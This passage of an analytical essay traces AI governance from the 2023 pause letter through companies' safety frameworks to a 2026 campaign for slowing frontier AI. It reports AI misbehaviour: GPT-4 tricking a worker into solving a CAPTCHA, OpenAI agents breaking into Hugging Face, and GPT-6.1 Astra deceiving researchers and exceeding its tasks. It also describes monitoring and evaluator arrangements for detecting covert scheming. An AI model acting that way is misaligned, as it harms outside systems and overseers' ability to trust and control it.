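FLI answered that people could be concerned about both present and future harms, and that it had supported laws against several present ones. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews partly support this. Many of the signatories worried most about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power, which Bender and her co-authors also feared. But the critics were right that a pause would not have remedied present harms. A pause in training larger models would have left GPT-4 on sale and done nothing for workers already being replaced or people misled by chatbots.

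Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because AI was already helping people in education, health care and food production. This objection applies less to a six-month delay in larger models than to a ban, since existing products would have stayed available. Ng added that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that they should not halt technologies they do not understand. FLI also looked to governments for enforcement if companies would not act, but Ng opposed such intervention.

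Others objected that a pause at GPT-4's level would stop OpenAI from advancing while its rivals caught up. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* makes this argument and observes that many signatories had ties to companies that stood to gain. FLI replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Later events support FLI on the timing: Google did not announce a model that it rated above GPT-4 until December 2023, and Anthropic followed in March 2024. But rivals would still have narrowed the gap during a pause, and OpenAI could reasonably have objected to losing part of its lead. If Altman was telling the truth, though, OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 for months, so it had less to lose by promising not to than the critics supposed.

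A pause might also have led to a larger jump later. While companies waited, manufacturers would have kept improving chips and researchers would have kept finding better methods, so the first model after the pause could have been a bigger step than usual. The size of this effect depends on the length of the pause. If the computing used in the largest training runs was growing fourfold a year, a six-month pause would have added one doubling to the jump, which is small compared with the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A pause of several years could have had a serious effect, unless it also limited how many chips companies could buy.

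Amodei raised a different objection three and a half years later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that the time to slow down had now come. He wrote that pausing "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He thought studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

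This objection has some merit, because safety researchers do learn more from models that actually misbehave. But the gap between 2023 and 2026 was not quite as wide as the analogy implies. FLI had already pointed to a test, described by OpenAI itself, in which GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA. The objection also applies to only part of what FLI wanted to do with the time. Regulators, auditors and liability rules take years to set up, and that work could begin without a more capable model. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the general case that safety progress takes time, even if AI systems do most of the safety research.

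Amodei also had an interest in the verdict, since Anthropic was among the companies that did not pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) was written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that instead wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China on an international slowdown.

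### Whether the letter changed the debate

When the six months ended, leaders of the Future of Life Institute said the letter had succeeded in other ways. Jaan Tallinn said he had supported it to make experts' growing fears "known to the world" and to see how people responded. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) lists what had followed the letter: hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law, and polls in which Americans favoured a slowdown.

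FLI had described its goal differently in March, when it told critics that "the central hope" was for the competing companies to pause and coordinate. Both accounts can be true, because campaigners often ask for more than they expect to get. The absence of a pause would not count as a failure if FLI had only wanted to change the debate, but its March statement shows that it also wanted a pause.

In September 2023, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reached a similar verdict to Tallinn's, concluding that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term, because the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told Axios that he now saw a British AI safety summit planned for November as the best hope of slowing development. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the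 letter had done damage. He said the people who wrote it were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed.

The strongest sign of a changed debate came in May, when more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the statement. The signatories included Altman, Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI (Goudarzi, 2023). Amodei also signed.

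Within ten weeks of refusing to join a call for a six-month pause, the heads of three frontier AI companies publicly agreed that their technology might contribute to human extinction. The statement they signed didn't require them to do anything, so it showed that they were willing to acknowledge the risk but gave little evidence of what they were willing to give up.

It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. ChatGPT came out four months before the letter and GPT-4 one week before, and either could have alarmed voters and politicians on its own. The European Commission had already proposed its AI law in 2021. FLI reports at least one direct link, which is that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, used the letter to urge governments to move faster on its AI ethics principles. The case that the letter led to the hearings, the summit and the polls rests mostly on timing.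 The letter probably brought some of them forward, because reporters and legislators could cite a long list of experts, but nobody has shown which would not have happened without it.

The attention the letter drew did not quickly lead to restraint. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, complained in September 2023 that people had talked a great deal and posed for photographs but done too little. Legislators had not yet turned any of the proposals into law.

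### From companies to governments

By the letter's first anniversary, FLI had given up on persuading the companies. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) acknowledged that they had not paused and had if anything sped up, investing heavily in the means to train still larger models. He welcomed the EU's AI Act, an American executive order and a declaration by 28 countries at the British summit, but thought that the most powerful systems remained largely ungoverned. "Safety and responsibility will have to be imposed from the outside", he wrote, and he called on legislators to impose them.

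FLI's next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, followed that logic. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Bengio, Hinton and Wozniak signed, as did people from opposite ends of American politics, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama.

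FLI's 2023 letter asked for a pause of a set length and left companies to organise it themselves. The new statement calls for a prohibition that would last until there is scientific consensus and public consent, conditions no company could meet alone. A prohibition also needs a government to enforce it. But FLI again left the problem of measurement to others, so legislators who took up the proposal would have to decide how to recognise a superintelligent system before anyone had finished building one.

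## Have AI companies kept their written safety commitments?

In July 2023, four months after the call for a pause, seven AI companies made written promises to the White House. They agreed to test their models, protect them from theft and tell the public more about them, but they did not agree to stop any work. Over the next two years, most of the leading companies also wrote their own policies, which promised specific safeguards once a model became dangerous enough. All of these public commitments were voluntary, meaning that no law required the companies to make them.

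Companies have kept many of their easier promises, as far as outsiders can tell. Four of the largest companies have weakened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. But in the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI slowed work on one model, paused a large training run and cancelled the release of another.

### What the companies promised

The White House obtained eight commitments from AI companies. The companies would attack their own models to find dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming, and share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would guard model weights and pay outsiders who reported flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, report their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

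*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records that eight more companies signed the commitments in September 2023 and that Apple signed in July 2024. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it exempted GPT-4 and Claude 2. No one was assigned to monitor compliance.

The promises that companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating at what point a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that point. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. As written, this went further than the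 six-month pause that most of these companies had ignored a year earlier, because it had no end date. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had reached them.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, which Anthropic (2026) counts among its policy's successes.

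### One promise, clause by clause

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May 2025 shows how such a promise was meant to work. Its weapons clause is the most useful example because Anthropic soon had to act on it.

The trigger was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic compared this help with what the same people could achieve with funding, up to a year and the online resources available in 2023. It admitted in a footnote that the comparison was hard to make in practice.

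Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had examined fully. This meant either a gain equivalent to four times as much training computation, or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. If the model was notably more capable, staff had to work out how people were most likely to misuse it, test versions without safety training, and estimate how much the results might soon improve. If they could not show that the model was well below the threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults, before going ahead.

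The consequence was a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the levels were modelled on those for handling dangerous pathogens, which resemble the four containment levels that NIH imposed in 1976. Under ASL-3, Anthropic had to make the model resistant to persistent attempts at misuse and protect its weights from criminals, corporate spies and most other thieves, though not from governments that singled out the company. If it could not do this at once, it could use temporary measures that gave equal assurance. If it could do neither, it would withdraw the model or, if the weights were not safe from theft, delete them. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

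The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes to the text, and the board could approve them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic had to publish each change before it took effect, but no outsider could veto one. Another footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

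Anthropic's commitment was closer to a binding restraint than anything in the Asilomar AI Principles. Keeping it could mean losing sales or training time, and the company promised to hire an outside reviewer roughly once a year. But the reviewer would check only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, and the penalty for a breach was damage to its reputation.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The clause required this because Anthropic could no longer show that its models were below the threshold, though it was not certain they had crossed it. It built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with weapons.

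The 14 May revision had also made the security standard easier to meet. Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights from employees with access to the systems that held them, or from any employee working for a foreign state. It explained that few employees could steal a model, and that attackers were more likely to trick the public version into helping them. The explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month it had to meet it, and did not need anyone else's agreement to do so.

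### What outsiders could measure

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each item, agreed on about 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places.

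Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports average 17%.) They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared private information with the government, and no company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

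These scores measure disclosure, which is not quite the same as compliance. A company that guards its weights well but describes none of its precautions would score zero, and it might have good reasons to keep them private. The companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting.

The scores also overstate how well some companies kept their commitments. Fourteen received full credit for marking AI-generated media, many of them because they made no audio or image models. Without those items, the overall average falls to about 47%. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A company could also score well for things it would have done anyway. For example, every company reported what its models could do, which helps advertise them.

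At least eight of the 20 companies that promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks had published nothing comparable a year after the deadline. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with frameworks of this kind in early 2026, including Anthropic, and some of those 12 may not have signed at Seoul. In July 2026, the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) were still urging two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), to publish a full framework.

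For the index, seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' own answers to a survey.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
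| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | Not available |

Counting published frameworks overstates compliance. xAI, for example, has a framework with thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and its reviewers graded companies against an absolute standard of safety, so low grades are unsurprising. The grades matter less here than the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain danger levels. Anthropic's own documents confirm that it did so, and OpenAI's show that it had left itself room to relax its requirements.

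### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic change the text

In 2018, after the staff protests over Maven, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed the Asilomar principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. He and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on national security, among other things.

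Google's pledge was one of the clearest promises any AI company had made, and Google deleted it when military work became more attractive. The deletion does not prove that Google has built a weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. The new version added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. OpenAI reasoned that such a release could change the level of risk that everyone already faced. It promised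 to confirm that the risk had changed, announce any adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The Decoder noted that overall risk must also not increase.

Anthropic had adopted a similar exception before OpenAI did. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund trace the broader footnote about competitors to the policy's second version, from October 2024, six months before OpenAI's clause. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", with companies copying one another's safeguards. By 2025 both companies also had a written exception for careless rivals, though nobody has shown that OpenAI copied Anthropic's.

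On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In the 2023 version, Anthropic had written that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, a passage PC Gamer quoted when the company dropped the commitment. In later versions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the new policy, it separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding measures into the second category. These included security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model.

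Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had passed a threshold, so crossing one had not persuaded governments or other companies to act. The second was that American politics had turned against regulation. The third was that a company might find the higher levels of protection impossible to achieve alone. For this it cited the research organisation RAND, which had described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported.

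The promise to pause is now much narrower. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The first applies when Anthropic has a clear lead and no competitor will soon catch up. The second applies when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider pausing".

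This leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic left it out deliberately, arguing that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to agree with it. They thought that Anthropic would probably never have paused, and that it was better to admit this than to retain a promise it would not honour. They also said the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because Anthropic made that judgement itself and crossing one could force an expensive pause. The new policy keeps the existing ASL-3 protections and requires regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that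 the company uses only internally.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments.

Anthropic did not formally break its commitment, since the policy always allowed the board to change it and Anthropic did so before reaching the higher levels. But people had relied on the promise because they expected Anthropic to honor it when it became hard to keep. Williams and Freund acknowledge that Anthropic let readers believe the commitment was firmer than the footnote made it. A promise does little to constrain a company that can withdraw it just before it applies.

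### Delays that cost something

Amodei gave a more favourable account in early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, where he said that "so far, fingers crossed, I think our commitments have held up pretty well". That was probably true, but the scaling policy had required little by then. Anthropic's models were still at the second safety level, which required only baseline protections, and the company rewrote the policy about a year later.

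Amodei's better example is older than the policy. Anthropic had a working version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and he said the company held it back for about six months because it was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race. If so, Anthropic made a large sacrifice by giving up a chance to launch the first famous chatbot. The account is Amodei's own, and no written promise required the delay. The company's refusal in 2026 to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public may be another example.

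In August 2026, OpenAI provided the clearest case of a company keeping a written promise. After internal tests, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI describes a model at this level as able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Anthropic had also acted on a risk it could not rule out in May 2025.

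Less than two weeks later, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also began to monitor its models' reasoning and actions more closely during development, and to halt any flagged process unless staff established within 30 minutes that the flag was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring raised the computing cost of the work it covered by about 20%.

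The framework was only part of the reason. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into outside systems, including Hugging Face's, during a test of its hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both that incident and Astra's test results. The company might have acted on the incident alone, because a company whose models attack other businesses faces lawsuits and angry regulators regardless of its policies. The delay to GPT-6 Astra was short, and the model went on sale in September.

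On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), it had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*) gives the same basic explanation, citing The New York Times.

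OpenAI cancelled a model that it had planned to launch in October and expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks carried out without human help. Companies often delay products, but they rarely cancel a finished one and say publicly that it was deceptive. OpenAI may also have done more than its framework required, because the framework's High and Critical levels concern what a model is able to do, not whether it tends to deceive.

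OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers who let a model work unsupervised do not want one that exceeds its instructions, especially not from a company that has just had to explain a break-in. OpenAI could afford the cancellation more easily because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

### Which promises held

Precise wording helped outsiders notice when a company changed its mind, but it did not stop the change. Google deleted its weapons pledge even though the wording was clear. No company has had to withdraw the vaguer White House commitments, partly because almost anything can satisfy a promise to "advance privacy."

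A better explanation is how much keeping a promise would hurt the company's business, especially when its rivals have made no such promise. Anthropic could build its ASL-3 safeguards on its own, at what it called reasonable cost, and keep selling its models. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because it had another model on sale. Anthropic's old promise to pause might have stopped it from training new models until it could build the required safeguards, while its competitors continued. Google's pledge would have kept it out of military work that competitors were pursuing.

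Companies also made their most ambitious promises about models that did not yet exist, when agreeing required no immediate sacrifice. Anthropic left the safeguards for its fourth level and above largely undefined in 2023, hoping to define them later, but then concluded that it could not promise to meet them alone. The biologists at Asilomar, by contrast, set rules for experiments they were ready to do the following week.

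None of these promises had outside enforcement, so enforcement cannot explain the difference. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but in every case described here the company itself decided whether to keep its promise. OpenAI's leaders can reject its internal safety group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. The Future of Life Institute has urged the company to remove the leaders' power to do this.

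These are only a few cases, and OpenAI's decisions in 2026 fit the pattern less well than the others. It paused its largest planned training run without waiting for Anthropic or Google to do the same, and it had not said when the run would resume when eWeek described the pause on 19 August. A short pause does not refute Anthropic's argument that a long one would let less careful developers take the lead, but it does show that a leading company can stop for a while on its own, at least after a serious accident.

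## Has the 2026 campaign to slow frontier AI bound anyone?

While OpenAI was pausing some of its own work in the summer of 2026, people across the industry had begun to campaign for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities without stopping it. Employees signed a petition in July. Several chief executives backed a slowdown in September, and six companies signed an accord at the White House later that month. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic gave something up by waiting, and outside evaluators now work inside the company and can check part of what it does. But no outsider can make any of these companies keep its promises, and by November AI models were improving faster than they had a year earlier.

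### From a petition to a three-step plan

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. They feared that once AI systems could do AI research themselves, capabilities might grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not yet exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

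The signatories wanted "the option to buy time" but did not ask anyone to slow down. They left open how to measure the pace of research, who would decide that it was too fast, and what would happen then. People could therefore sign even if their companies had no plans to slow down. The signatories were very different from those of the 2023 letter. They included Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei with four of his co-founders at Anthropic. Like the biologists of 1974, some of them could have slowed the work themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained that nobody had because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

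In his first pacing essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally badly behaved but more capable agents could take over the entire internet. The second was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer because models were helping to build their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

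He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some forms of agreement would need government help because of competition law. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting evaluators, whatever other companies did.

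Amodei wanted evaluators because nobody could verify a slowdown without them. The slowdown itself would come from agreements between companies and between governments, but he gave no rate, threshold or date for either. He hoped to gain time before models reached critical levels of capability, and said even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if researchers used it well.

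Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis supported the essay the same day, and Altman promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a slowdown. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. The challenge was reasonable because each chief executive controlled at least one company's pace. But each also had to worry about competitors, and talking to them carried a legal risk. Within a week, chatbot subscribers were suing four of the companies over their leaders' statements.

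### What six companies signed at the White House

The government responded on 29 September, when Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the accord has nothing to do with the prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute wants.

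Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor. An independent board committee should hear from all these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards.

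Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies took on no new legal duties, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

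Zuckerberg signed too, 17 days after Amodei's essay. He didn't have to change his mind about slowing down, because none of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may train more capable models. The signatories also named no level of risk at which training would have to stop. If an auditor finds a fault, the company should fix it, but it may apparently carry on in the meantime.

People who prefer self-regulation see the accord's limited restraints as a merit. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

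The accord had no deadlines at first. In October the White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the following deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

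| Deadline | What each company said it would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether it is complying |

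Deadlines help because anyone can ask a company on New Year's Day who its auditor is. But the companies set a date only for hiring auditors, not for finishing the audits. A contract signed on 30 December for work starting in the summer would satisfy the wording. The companies will also write the minimum standards themselves, and they promised only to aim for the board meeting. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still described the accord as "nonbinding" on the day the companies agreed to the dates.

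The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was signed on 9 November, after the accord but before its deadlines. Its signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a company that skips outside testing can say that testing was not appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

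### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic kept its first promise in 11 weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by the end of November the company had given METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture what it calls "employee-like access".

Some evidence also suggests that outsiders will contradict a company that gives them access. METR, which had seen Anthropic's internal data, said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Someone who read only the August report could not have known this. But Anthropic still controlled what the public saw, and it redacted parts of METR's November assessment.

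OpenAI moved more slowly and promised less. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the terms of several of the agreements.

Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it while OpenAI used them internally, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR decides what to look at within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.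 Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles ordinary contract work.

Apollo's publishing terms are fairly strong. OpenAI may ask it to leave out confidential information, but may not ask it to omit a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If Apollo does leave something out, it may explain how the omission weakens its report. But Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

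Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but argues that they fall short of Altman's 12 September pledge. OpenAI did not mention the pledge and presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a claim he finds plausible. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

The critics are right about the wording. OpenAI's assessors receive access according to "what each evaluation needs", which works well for questions that someone has thought of in advance, whereas an employee who notices something odd can ask around and follow it up. Four months is also short for verifying a slowdown that might last for years. But OpenAI calls this a first phase, and studying its largest training run is more than a token assignment.

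The episode is a good test of what Amodei calls the race to the top, his theory that competitors copy one company's good practices to win recruits, customers and favourable press. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and finds that this makes other companies much more interested in the practice. In this case, OpenAI copied Anthropic within about two months, but it copied a weaker version.

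Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. The two have similar access, but a bank supervisor reports to an authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank cannot remove the supervisor. METR and Apollo are in these companies by agreement with the companies. Amodei gave evaluators the job of verifying, reporting and assessing, but not the power to stop a training run.

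### What Anthropic gave up

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced measures that went beyond letting people watch. The most striking was a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied by January.

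Some headlines described this as a pause in releasing a model. Anthropic had separately held back some launches because its classifiers for catching misuse were not good enough, and it had limited its employees' use of another model while it improved its monitoring.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These transfers have attracted less attention than the six-week delay but may matter more, because the delay ends in January unless Amodei extends it, whereas he described the first group's reassignment as indefinite.

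The last measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, because each new model would start helping to build the next one a little later. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as Anthropic's trial.

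It is unclear how much of a sacrifice this was. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. Many things affect a share price on any given morning, but investors clearly did not expect the delay to ruin the company. On the discussion site LessWrong, one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause that had been announced so publicly.

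The same doubt applied to OpenAI's gap before training GPT-5 in 2023. This time Amodei described a decision to change the schedule, which he made after Anthropic had let in evaluators who could confirm when pretraining began. But an evaluator would also need to see the company's earlier plans to tell whether it had given anything up.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of what Anthropic risked losing to OpenAI or Google, but it is less useful for judging how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive.

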